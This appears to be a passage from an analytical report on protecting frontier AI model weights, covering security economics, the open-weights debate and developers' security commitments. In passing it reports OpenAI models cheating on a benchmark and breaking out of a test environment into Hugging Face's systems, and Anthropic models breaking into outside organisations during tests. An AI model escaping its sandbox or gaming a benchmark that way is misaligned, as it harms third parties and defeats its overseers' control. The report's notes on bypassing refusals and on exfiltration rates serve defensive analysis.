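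Other holders' choices can make the problem worse. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied public goods, which benefit people whether or not they helped pay for them. He pointed out that the amount of a public good can be the smallest contribution (the weakest-link rule) or the largest (the best-shot rule), whereas economists had usually assumed it was the sum of all contributions.

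Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied these rules to computer security. He compared a weakest-link system to a city wall of uneven height, where the city's safety depends on the lowest point. In his model, each participant chooses an amount of effort, x, which costs c per unit, and gains v if the system holds. The probability that it holds, P, depends on the smallest effort that anyone makes. With two participants, the first one therefore tries to maximise

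v₁ × P(min(x₁, x₂)) − c₁x₁

Once one of two participants is working as hard as the other, any further effort it makes costs money and achieves nothing. Varian concluded that the participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines how reliable the whole system is.

Suppose, for example, that each $1 million spent on security removes about 63 percent of the remaining chance of a leak. A holder that would lose $50 million from a leak would spend enough to cut the chance to 2 percent if it were the only holder. One that would lose only $6.7 million would stop at 15 percent. If both hold the same weights and thieves target the less secure one, the more careful holder has no financial reason to go below 15 percent. Yet their combined spending and expected losses would be lowest if both spent enough to reach 3.5 percent.

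In reality, the careful holder would probably not relax so far, because a company may face lawsuits and embarrassment if the weights leak from its own servers, but not if they leak from someone else's. The example is more convincing about the other holder, since a laboratory or business partner that did not pay to train a model may have much less to lose from a leak than its developer, and so less reason to protect the weights.

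Varian also found that weakest-link systems become less reliable as more participants join, if their security costs differ. A larger group is more likely to include someone for whom security is very expensive, and that participant sets the level of security for everyone. This is the closest the economic theory comes to the claim that a longer list of holders is more dangerous.

One result from the same model favours the opposite side. Varian showed that participants with the same costs and benefits choose the best level of security for the group, however many of them there are, because each knows that cutting back would lower the minimum and harm itself. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* supports this reasoning. When people contributed in turn, free riding (relying on other people's contributions) was lowest under the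 weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule.

The weakest-link rule alone therefore doesn't explain why a group of similar, well-funded developers would neglect security. But Varian's result covers only the participants' costs and benefits. If a leaked model helps someone attack a hospital, the hospital is harmed but had no say in the developers' security budgets. When leaks harm outsiders, even identical developers will spend too little on security.

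If one holder finds a flaw in shared software and circulates a fix, all the others benefit, so each would prefer that somebody else did the work. In Varian's model, the participant with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free ride. One rich company that cares enough could therefore keep shared software well protected, but the software could be badly protected if every company expects another to take charge.

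### How one holder's carelessness discourages others

Kunreuther and Heal asked when it makes sense to protect yourself if danger can also come from someone else. In their main example, an airline can check the bags its own passengers hand in, but a bomb may arrive in a bag from another airline that did not check it.

They gave an example with two airlines. An airline that doesn't check its bags has a 20 percent chance of loading a bomb that destroys one of its own planes and a 10 percent chance of passing one to the other airline. An explosion costs 1,000 and checking bags costs 185. If the other airline checks its bags, checking is worthwhile because it prevents an expected loss of 200. If the other airline doesn't, an airline that checks has an expected cost of 285 (185 for the checks and 100 for the bomb that may still arrive), while one that doesn't check has an expected cost of 280.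 Checking is then no longer worth the money, even though both airlines would be better off if both did it.

Thus two outcomes are stable, one where both airlines check their bags and one where neither does, because each airline is acting sensibly given what the other does. Kunreuther and Heal found the same pattern for larger groups of identical airlines. They also found that, on a computer network where an intruder in one machine can reach all the others, the incentive to protect any one machine falls towards zero as the number of unprotected machines rises.

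Holders of the same weights resemble the computers more than the airlines, because a leak from any one of them can harm them all. A holder's own precautions are useful only if nobody else leaks the weights. In the earlier illustration, four other holders, each with a 2 percent risk of a leak, would reduce the value of those precautions by 8 percent. If one of the four had a 15 percent risk instead, the reduction would be 20 percent. About fifty other holders at 2 percent would reduce the value by almost two thirds.

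This kind of discouragement is probably weak when there are only a few holders and they are fairly careful. A more important reason for underspending seems to be that holders don't have to compensate outsiders for the harm they cause. Discouragement could become serious if the developer shared the weights widely, or if holders came to expect a leak from somebody within a year or two.

### Security that rivals do not match

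Google applies similar reasoning in its safety policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The framework recommends a level of security for models that reach certain dangerous abilities, but adds that these recommendations will be effective only if the entire frontier AI field applies them, and "of limited social utility if not". The other holders here are rival developers with models of similar ability, rather than partners with copies of Google's. Google DeepMind (2025) called securing frontier models a "collective-action problem" when it announced an earlier version of the framework.

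The framework gives Google some freedom to act on this reasoning. For a model with a dangerous ability, Google can apply the recommended security level or judge that the existing security is adequate for another reason, such as matching or exceeding what others apply to models with similar abilities or risks. Google may also lower a recommendation if a model cannot do anything meaningfully different from publicly available models with weaker protection.

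A developer that relied on these provisions would behave much like the careful participant in Varian's model, who sees no point in doing better than the least careful one. If every developer used its rivals as the standard, they could all remain at a low level of security. The framework permits this but doesn't require it, and Google says that its actual security may commonly exceed the recommended minimum. In the February 2025 version, Google went further and wrote that its own adoption of the protocols "may depend on" whether others adopted similar ones, but it had removed those words from the same passage by version 3.0.

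Google recommends its strictest protection, roughly equivalent to RAND's SL4, for a model that could fully automate, at about the same cost, the work of any Google team trying to improve AI. It stresses that the whole field must adopt this level of protection. A thief with such a model and enough computing power might quickly develop much more capable ones, so a single careless developer could undo the benefit of everyone else's spending on security. But SL4 slows research so much that the whole field is unlikely to adopt it voluntarily.

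### Shortening the list or raising the standard

Some people conclude from the danger of added holders that fewer organisations should have the weights, and some of them would limit the weights to a single project. Others conclude that any organisation may have the weights if it protects them well enough. The same formula supports both conclusions, but they can lead to very different decisions.

In the example of four careful holders and one careless one, with independent risks, the chance of at least one breach is 21.6 percent. Removing the careless holder lowers it to 7.8 percent, and improving that holder's security to match the others lowers it to 9.6 percent. Removing a careful holder instead still leaves it at 20 percent. A rule that only limits the number of holders might therefore barely reduce the risk if it removed a careful one.

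With four equally careful holders, the choice between removing holders and improving their security is closer. Halving every holder's risk from 2 percent to 1 percent reduces the chance of a breach from 7.8 to 3.9 percent, about the same as removing two holders. The developer would have to decide whether better security at all four costs more than losing two partners. If attackers always target the weakest holder, removing two of the four doesn't lower the risk, but halving every holder's risk still halves the total.

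Shortening the list of holders is easier to check than improving their security, because a developer knows whether it has sent a partner the weights but may not know whether the partner's security is as good as promised. Gipiškis and colleagues noted that a developer can vet people once and have them sign an agreement before they receive the weights, but that such agreements often do little to prevent unauthorised use or distribution. If a partner needs only remote queries, the developer can let it use the model without giving it the weights.

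A standard needs someone to enforce it. Making holders pay for leaks works badly as enforcement if nobody can tell whose copy leaked. Kunreuther and Heal noted that investigators needed many months of forensic work to trace the bag containing the bomb that destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988. Tracing stolen weights would probably be harder, because the theft leaves no wreckage to examine.

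Varian identified another weakness of liability in weakest-link systems, where everybody has to take care. Under strict liability, a holder that causes a leak must compensate the others even if it was careful, so a holder that expects full compensation has little reason to protect its own copy. Varian favoured a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and only those who fall below it have to pay. Everyone would also know what level of security to expect from the others. A duty of reasonable protection, like the one in New York's RAISE bill, would apply the same idea to model weights.

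Regular inspections could identify a careless holder before its weights leak. Kunreuther and Heal suggested using private inspectors to help enforce government rules, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for rigorous outside assessment of leading AI companies' safety and security practices. But inspectors need to know what attackers can do. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues point out that developers lack governments' access to classified intelligence about threats. Most private inspectors presumably lack it too.

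A standard might spread without a law covering every holder. Kunreuther and Heal suggested that an airline association could require its members to check all bags, and that members could refuse bags from airlines that did not. In *You Only Die Once*, Heal and Kunreuther (2003) worked out the conditions for "tipping", in which investment in protection by some participants leads the rest to invest too. A developer could similarly refuse to give weights to any cloud company or laboratory below a stated security level. If several major developers demanded the same level, a cloud company that wanted their business would have to reach it.

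This pressure works only on organisations that need somebody else's weights, so it would not reach a rival that trains its own frontier model.

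## The case that restriction buys little and wide release is safer

Restricting a model's weights protects people only until anyone can download an equally capable model. Advocates of open weights argue that such a model now appears within months, and that rivals can catch up sooner without stealing the weights, by training on the restricted model's answers or learning how its developer built it. They also say restriction keeps useful tools from people who defend computer networks and makes it harder for outsiders to find a model's flaws. If they are right, the number of developers who hold the weights matters less than either side of the earlier argument assumes.

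### The open letter of July 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. A week later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), as Fortune (2026) reported. The letter had 25 signatories at launch, including Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and Hugging Face, a site where people share models. By August 2 it had 235 (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Google and OpenAI signed, although they sell mostly closed models, but Anthropic did not.

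Much of the letter is about competition and cost, but the signatories also make an argument about security. They write that closed models can be breached or misused, or can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". They argue that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that open weights let more people look for flaws and develop safeguards. They concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

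The letter doesn't ask developers to publish every model. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* points to its passage about keeping frontier-scale models for the problems that need them and using cheaper, specialised ones elsewhere. A developer could therefore sign the letter and still keep its best model closed, as OpenAI does.

Companies on both sides have money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models to run, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn their revenue from models that only they control. In his reply to the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that his company had never advocated a ban on open weights and that he agreed with much of the economic case. He disputed the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop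 and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

### How long secrecy lasts

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimated gap had widened slightly from about three months in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Both estimates are far below MIRI's early 2024 estimate of about two years.

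The performance gap between open and closed models looks wider in points than in months. It averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, expects open models to remain in "perpetual catch-up" and warns that a single figure doesn't show which abilities they have matched.

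Hacking is the best-measured dangerous ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, and reported the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag behind the frontier at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

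Other estimates are similar. The Decoder reported that Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months in offensive hacking ability. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai reported that its own GLM-5.3 beat leading models from both Anthropic and OpenAI on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, but one good test result evidently doesn't mean that the whole gap has closed.

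The lag may not stay this short. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured, and AISI said it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat them. The lag also depends on developers choosing to publish their weights. Epoch's data list Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as available only through an interface. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model.

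### What defenders can do in a few months

Supporters of restriction can accept all these measurements and still argue that a few months is long enough to fix a lot of software. In a two-week collaboration between Anthropic and Mozilla, Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity and sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users. If AISI's short tasks are a fair guide, nobody could download a model with similar skills until about four months after Opus 4.6 came out. Mozilla later received early access to Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, roughly as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

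But a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and the model turned eight of them into working attacks on browsers that had not yet been updated. It also built eight attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, each of which gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Open models can do some of this too. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had attacked six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

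The lag therefore most helps people whose software updates itself quickly. Four months may be plenty for a browser but far too short for a hospital's old equipment. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open release, as saying that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week while a hospital cannot.

### Copying abilities without the weights

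Stealing the weights is only one way to catch up. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported this as an allegation. In July senior US officials called the practice "stealing", and in September three US agencies issued the warning, described earlier, about six Chinese firms.

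Anthropic is well placed to count suspicious accounts from its own logs, but it can't tell from the number of exchanges how much a rival's model learned from them. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* says that nobody outside knows how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' own ingenuity. The evidence that large-scale distillation happens is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any claim about how far it has shortened the lag.

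Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, and developers use it on their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. The letter's signatories wanted lawmakers to pursue unlawful extraction without restricting distillation itself, and Amodei agreed that the law should target the abuse.

Advocates of openness can still argue that even perfect security for the weights does not prevent distillation. The counterargument is that distillation gives a rival only part of what theft would. A distilled model is trained on the original's answers, so it gains little from questions the original refuses to answer, and the process must be repeated when a better model appears. Amodei believes distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it.

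They still need computing power as well. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000, according to leaked remarks that Transformer reported. Someone who stole finished weights would not need to do that training.

Distillation also gives developers a reason to be more careful about who uses their models. A rival cannot easily distil a model that its developer offers only to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos. Publishing the weights would make distillation easier, since anyone could then generate unlimited answers without an account. Fear of distillation is one reason the leading American developers don't publish even their older models, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*.

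### Ideas that leak in conversation

Rivals can also learn the techniques behind a model, which employees can give away in conversation. RAND's July 2026 study of these "algorithmic insights" lists 44 ways to steal them and 38 ways to steal weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that even a glimpse of a screen can reveal some insights, so protecting computers is not enough.

Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, in which each employee learns only what the job requires, so few people know a complete technique. They propose five levels of protection, much like the levels for weights. The first two mostly extend ordinary company practice, and the third adds formal classification and stronger controls on insiders. At the top two levels, a company may have to restrict remote work, travel and communication.

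Few research companies would want to work that way, which makes it more likely that ideas will spread whatever happens to the weights. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies can make meaningful improvements at every level, and a criminal who cannot train a model can do little with a leaked idea.

Insights also leak from different places than weights do. A cloud company that serves a finished model needs the weights but has little need to know how the developer chose the training data or designed its experiments. Removing that company's copy means the weights can leak from one fewer place, but it leaves the insights about as exposed as before. A developer worried mainly about its ideas would do better to improve security among its own staff and in its own offices.

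### Whether defenders need the weights

The best evidence that restriction can hurt defenders comes from an attack on Hugging Face. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Axios reported that when Hugging Face tried to analyse records of the attack, commercial closed models refused to help because the material looked dangerous. The company turned to open models it could run itself. The Next Web reported that one of them was GLM-5.2.

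Better access rules could have solved this problem without open weights. A developer can lift some restrictions for organisations whose identity it has checked, and Mozilla got a lot done without holding Anthropic's weights. But a victim may need help within hours and may not be a trusted customer of any developer. It may also be unwilling to send confidential records to an outside company. AISI lists private hosting as a benefit of open models, along with the assurance that a provider cannot change or withdraw a model that people depend on.

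Attackers get the same benefits. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. The open models were also cheaper. One long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, which was less capable.

Whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers probably depends on the kind of attack. A software company can find a flaw with the same model an attacker would use, then send out a fix. Amodei fears that biology is different, because a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. The Center for AI Safety expects attackers to have the advantage in general. AISI tested only hacking and warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities, so the evidence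 from software cannot settle the question for biology.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

The letter's signatories compare open weights with open-source software, whose code anyone can read and improve. The comparison has some merit. AISI says that certain kinds of safety research, including some of its own, require access to weights. A developer with a commercial interest in its model may also overlook problems that an independent researcher would report.

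However, the comparison is weaker than it first appears because a programmer can read a program's code and see what it does, whereas researchers only partly understand what a model's weights mean. The Chinese news agency Xinhua also points out in its report on American policy, *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), that developers of open-weight models need not publish their training data or complete code.

When researchers find a security hole in open-source software, its users want the fix because the hole endangers them, whereas someone misusing a model does not want its flaws fixed. Scrutiny may therefore improve the developer's next model more than the copies already in circulation. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training as a possible way to make open models safer, and says tests should decide whether such methods work.

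The warning about single points of failure is mostly about dependence on one supplier. If thousands of hospitals used the same closed model, an outage or a hidden flaw could affect all of them. Having several developers reduces that danger, and so does letting several cloud companies run the same model. But the second approach gives more companies a copy of the weights, which can make the weights easier to steal.

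### American policy since 2024

The US government has so far been reluctant to restrict open weights. NTIA's *Recommendations*, part of its 2024 report, concluded that there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions then or to rule them out in the future. It advised the government to collect evidence and keep the option of acting.

NTIA also wanted officials to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and open models gaining it. Restrictions work best before that time runs out. With a runway of about four months, the government would have to notice a danger, agree on a response and carry it out faster than legislatures usually act.

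The Trump administration introduced a review of new models in 2026 but left out most open ones. An executive order in June let the government access certain models in the 30 days before their release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported in August that the resulting framework was voluntary and would exempt open models. Xinhua reported that it covers closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, but that an open model might come under review later if its abilities jumped suddenly. In November a White House official told Reuters that the administration's policy was "strong support" for open weights, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, while the government considered tougher action against Chinese models.

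This seems backwards as a security policy. A developer can withdraw or repair a closed model after release, so testing beforehand matters more for an open one. Amodei wants mandatory tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and believes that even China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system in which a model's demonstrated safety determines how openly its developer may release it. Under the Manhattan Institute's plan, American developers would publish capable models on a predictable schedule once the models had passed independent tests, in exchange for legal protection when the developers cooperate on security.

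### What a short lag does to the danger of a breach

Suppose that open models match a closed model L months after its developer finishes it. A thief who steals the weights after t months gains a head start of L − t months over people who wait for the open model. If each of n holders has a small chance h of a breach each month, the average head start that thieves can expect is approximately

n × h × L² / 2

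The lag appears squared because a shorter lag both leaves less time for a breach and reduces how long stolen weights stay useful. Halving the lag therefore cuts the expected head start by about three quarters, while halving the number of equally careful holders only halves it.

The table uses the same invented yearly risks as before, with breaches assumed to be independent. The lags are Epoch's overall average, the upper end of AISI's range for hacking, and MIRI's old estimate.

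| Lag | Chance of a breach in time, four holders at 2% | With a fifth at 2% | With a fifth at 15% | Thief's typical head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.7% | 3.3% | 7.8% | 2 months |
| 7 months | 4.6% | 5.7% | 13.2% | 3.5 months |
| 24 months | 14.9% | 18.3% | 38.5% | 12 months |

Adding a careful fifth holder increases the expected head start by about 13 days if the lag is two years, but by less than half a day if it is four months. A developer could also wait until open models had caught up before sharing an older model with a laboratory. A leak from the laboratory would then give criminals little they could not already download.

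This is the strongest form of the open-weight argument about who holds the weights, but it depends on how far open models lag in the ability that matters. A four-month average lag is not reassuring if open models are two years behind in designing dangerous viruses. The calculation also counts every month equally, and the first month may be much worse than the others if defenders have not begun to prepare. For a model that could speed up AI research, even a short head start might be valuable to a rival state.

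The argument is also partly circular. The lag between closed and open models is short because developers such as Z.ai and Moonshot keep publishing strong models. If they stopped, a closed model's abilities would stay scarce for longer and a breach would matter more. Each publisher can point out that similar models are already available, even though its own releases help make that true.

A short lag between the newest models and those the public can download is also less reassuring when a thief can come back. A single stolen model would lose its advantage within months, but developers keep replacing their best models, and a spy who stayed inside a holder's network could take each new one as it arrived and stay ahead of the public.

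## How well the leading developers protect their weights

The argument for leaving weights with a few developers assumes that those developers guard them well. The most direct public estimate is unconfirmed. It puts OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, which is probably not enough to stop a major intelligence agency. The rest of the evidence comes from what the companies promise, what their protections can do, and how far recent intruders got.

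### What five companies have promised

Large American developers publish frameworks that explain how they will handle dangerous models, and most of these cover the security of weights. The newest is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the ninth version of its policy, which took effect in July. Google's framework also dates from 2026. The table's entries for OpenAI, Meta and xAI describe frameworks from 2025. Developers revise these documents often, so those entries may be out of date.

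| Developer and date | Attacker to stop | Insiders | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Most attackers; SL4 only as a recommendation to the whole industry | Plans close monitoring; recommends that the industry restrict even chief executives | Yearly review of procedures; review of risk reports in some cases |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No class of attacker named | Access only for those who need it | Regular security audits by third parties |
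| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Recommended levels up to roughly SL4, depending on the model's abilities | No separate rule | No security audit specified |
| Meta, February 2025 | Hackers and thieves in general | Only a small group may reach the most dangerous models | No security audit specified |
| xAI, August 2025 | A motivated thief who does not work for a state | No separate rule | No security audit specified |

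None of the five companies promised unconditionally to reach SL4, though they may take precautions that they don't publish. xAI's commitment was the most concrete, but it didn't cover theft by intelligence agencies. Meta said it would prevent theft of its most dangerous models as far as this was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Google may decide that matching its rivals' security is enough.

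Anthropic now separates what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and only the industry recommendations include SL4. It recommends SL4 for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate the work of large research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI itself. For models in the first group, its own plan is to extend its existing protections, called ASL-3, to more kinds of use. The company argues that if one developer paused to improve its defences while others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. When it explained the change in February 2026, Anthropic also cited RAND's judgement that strong protection against states was not yet possible.

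Anthropic goes further in one promise. It will delay development if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, along the lines of its industry recommendations. A company in a close race will rarely have such evidence about its competitors.

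Anthropic's policy requires good arguments about safety more often than specific security measures. The AI commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. Outside reviewers could answer this objection, but their role is limited so far. Anthropic must obtain a full outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. It must also arrange a review, which may be private, if its oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, asks for one. The trust also approves the choice of reviewers. Anthropic looks for reviewers with experience testing models for dangerous abilities, which is a different skill from breaking into computer networks. A third party checks each year whether Anthropic followed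 its procedures, but this review does not assess whether the procedures worked.

As written, OpenAI's promise of regular security audits was therefore stronger than Anthropic's. But the public learns little from an audit unless somebody publishes the result and the standard the auditor used.

### Anthropic's exception for some insiders

In May 2025 Anthropic began applying its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Eight days before the model's release, it had narrowed the list of people those protections had to stop. The earlier wording excluded only highly sophisticated insiders controlled by a state. According to Anthropic's record of changes to its policy (2026), the new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

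In the 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, "sophisticated" covered any insider who had lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who could request temporary access to them. The exception therefore applied to the people best placed to steal the weights, even if they knew little about hacking. RAND includes insiders among the attackers that an SL3 system should stop, so ASL-3 required less than SL3 on this point, despite the similar name.

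Critics argued that the definition could also include staff at cloud companies who can access the machines that run Claude. If so, the standard would not cover a spy inside one of Anthropic's partners. Defenders of the policy replied that these staff can access the machines but are not authorised to touch the weights, and that Anthropic still had to protect against them. The wording seems open to both readings. Even if the standard excludes such a theft, Anthropic might still take precautions against it.

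Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and the newest version is more ambitious about insiders in one respect. It recommends that once models can automate AI research, even malicious employees with the highest access, including the chief executive and the most privileged engineers, should be unable to use the models to cause a catastrophe. But this is again a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic itself promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, the standard that contained the exception.

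Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) sets a public goal, though not a firm commitment, to keep central records of all the company's critical AI development by January 1, 2027, and by the same date to have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by employees and by the company's own models. This monitoring might catch an engineer who copies files at night, but it is less likely to catch one whose job involves copying the same files every day.

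### What the main protections can do

RAND advises developers to keep few copies of the weights. Each copy needs its own guards, records and limits, so having fewer copies makes every other protection easier. The other measures control who can reach a copy and how fast data can leave it.

Two-person approval means that no employee can open or copy the weights alone. In October 2024 Anthropic described plans to end permanent high-level access to its weights. An employee who needed them would have to give a reason, confirm the request with a hardware device and get a colleague's approval, and would then receive only temporary access. This hinders both a dishonest employee and an outsider who has stolen one employee's password.

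Requiring a second person to approve each request for the weights works much better when few people have access. Suppose, with invented figures, that each person has an independent 0.5 percent chance in a year of being willing to steal the weights, and that any two willing people could approve each other's requests. Among 20 people, the chance that at least one is willing is 9.5 percent, and the chance that at least two are is 0.45 percent. Among 300 people, those chances rise to 78 percent and 44 percent. In practice, the chances may not be independent, because a spy agency that has recruited one employee may look for a second. A busy colleague may also approve a request without reading it.

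Isolated machines have no connection to the internet, or only a very narrow one. A remote hacker can't reach them directly and has to find someone to carry in malicious software or carry out a drive. This protection slows researchers down, since they may have to work in a particular room and wait for approval to move data. A developer also can't fully isolate a model that it sells to the public, because the model has to receive customers' questions and send back answers.

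A cap on outbound data limits how fast anything can leave the machines that hold the weights. At 10 megabits a second, copying a two-terabyte file would take about 18.5 days. An intruder with twelve hours of access would leave with 54 gigabytes, less than 3 percent of the file. Research on compressing models shortens these times by making the files smaller.

A company can still sell text under a low cap on outgoing data. A line limited to ten megabits a second can carry roughly 200,000 words a second, although images and video need far more capacity. The harder problem is that a popular model runs in many places. If fifty sites each hold a copy and each has its own 10-megabit line, together they can send out two terabytes in about nine hours. The developer therefore has to limit the total as well as each line, which is harder when other companies operate some of the sites.

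A bandwidth cap also only slows a theft, which leaves more time for somebody to notice it. For copying two terabytes to take 14 months, about as long as the SolarWinds hackers went undetected, a developer would have to cap the connection at about 0.4 megabits a second. Better detection allows a looser cap, which is one reason to combine a cap with other measures. Anthropic's 2024 plans included fake model weights, which no honest employee has any reason to open, so an attempt to open them would reveal an intruder.

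### Whether anyone has stolen a developer's weights

In December 2025, Bengio and colleagues found that there was no confirmed public case of weight theft. That still appears to be true at the end of October 2026, although several intruders have got into the companies that own the weights.

How reassuring the lack of reported thefts is depends on how likely the public would be to hear of one. Suppose someone believed there was a 30 percent chance that a spy agency had stolen a frontier model. If nine out of ten such thefts became public, hearing of none should lower that estimate to about 4 percent. If only two out of ten did, the estimate should fall only to about 26 percent.

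The lower rate of discovery seems closer to the truth for theft by a state. A spy agency has good reason to run a stolen model on its own machines, where nobody outside would see it. The developer may never notice the copying. If it does, it may not have to tell anyone, because California's rule covers the theft of weights only once it has led to death or injury. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed counting any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, which would close that gap.

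A criminal gang that stole a leading model would probably sell it, use it or demand a ransom, and someone would reveal the theft. The lack of reported thefts is therefore better evidence that criminals have not stolen frontier weights than that states have not.

Even elected officials struggle to learn what happens inside these companies. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into outside organisations during security tests. It said it ran the tests on separate machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems. In a letter that his office later published, Rep. Casar complained that the company had not fully answered his questions. He still wanted to know which internal systems a compromised model could reach and whether there had been other incidents. Anthropic's first risk report, from February 2026, ran to more than 100 pages, about two of them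 on the security of its weights. Secrecy about defences is reasonable, but it means outsiders have to judge those defences by the break-ins that become public.

### The Cathedral intrusion

On October 26, 2026, The Washington Post reported that a security start-up called Cathedral had entered Anthropic's internal systems. Cathedral was working under an Anthropic programme that pays outsiders who find and report flaws. Its researchers tried for several days to break in and failed. They then gave the task to AI agents, which found a way in within 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

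The agents got in through sales and administrative software that Anthropic buys from other companies. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal Slack messages, as well as contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. Anthropic says that Cathedral did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the company's source code or its model weights.

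Inc. Russia adds that some of the Slack messages concerned Anthropic's most advanced models. An intruder could therefore have learned some of the techniques that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worry about, even without access to the weights. After Cathedral reported its findings in early October, Anthropic switched off the affected services and restored them only when the suppliers confirmed that they had fixed the flaws. Anthropic found no sign that anyone else had exploited the flaws.

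Both companies have a commercial interest in how the episode is presented. According to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026), Cathedral sells AI security to businesses and the US government, so a frightening report is good advertising. Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, says its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and that it cut off access the same day. It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Post, considered them serious and thought Anthropic could have done much better.

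The direct attack on Anthropic's own software failed, which is mildly reassuring, but Cathedral got in through third-party applications. In its policy, Anthropic recommends central control over such applications as a precaution against opportunistic theft of weights, and says it expects to meet this part of its recommendations continuously. The breach shows a weakness in a precaution that Anthropic itself considers relevant to protecting its weights, though it doesn't show that the weights were within reach.

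### Other break-ins of 2026

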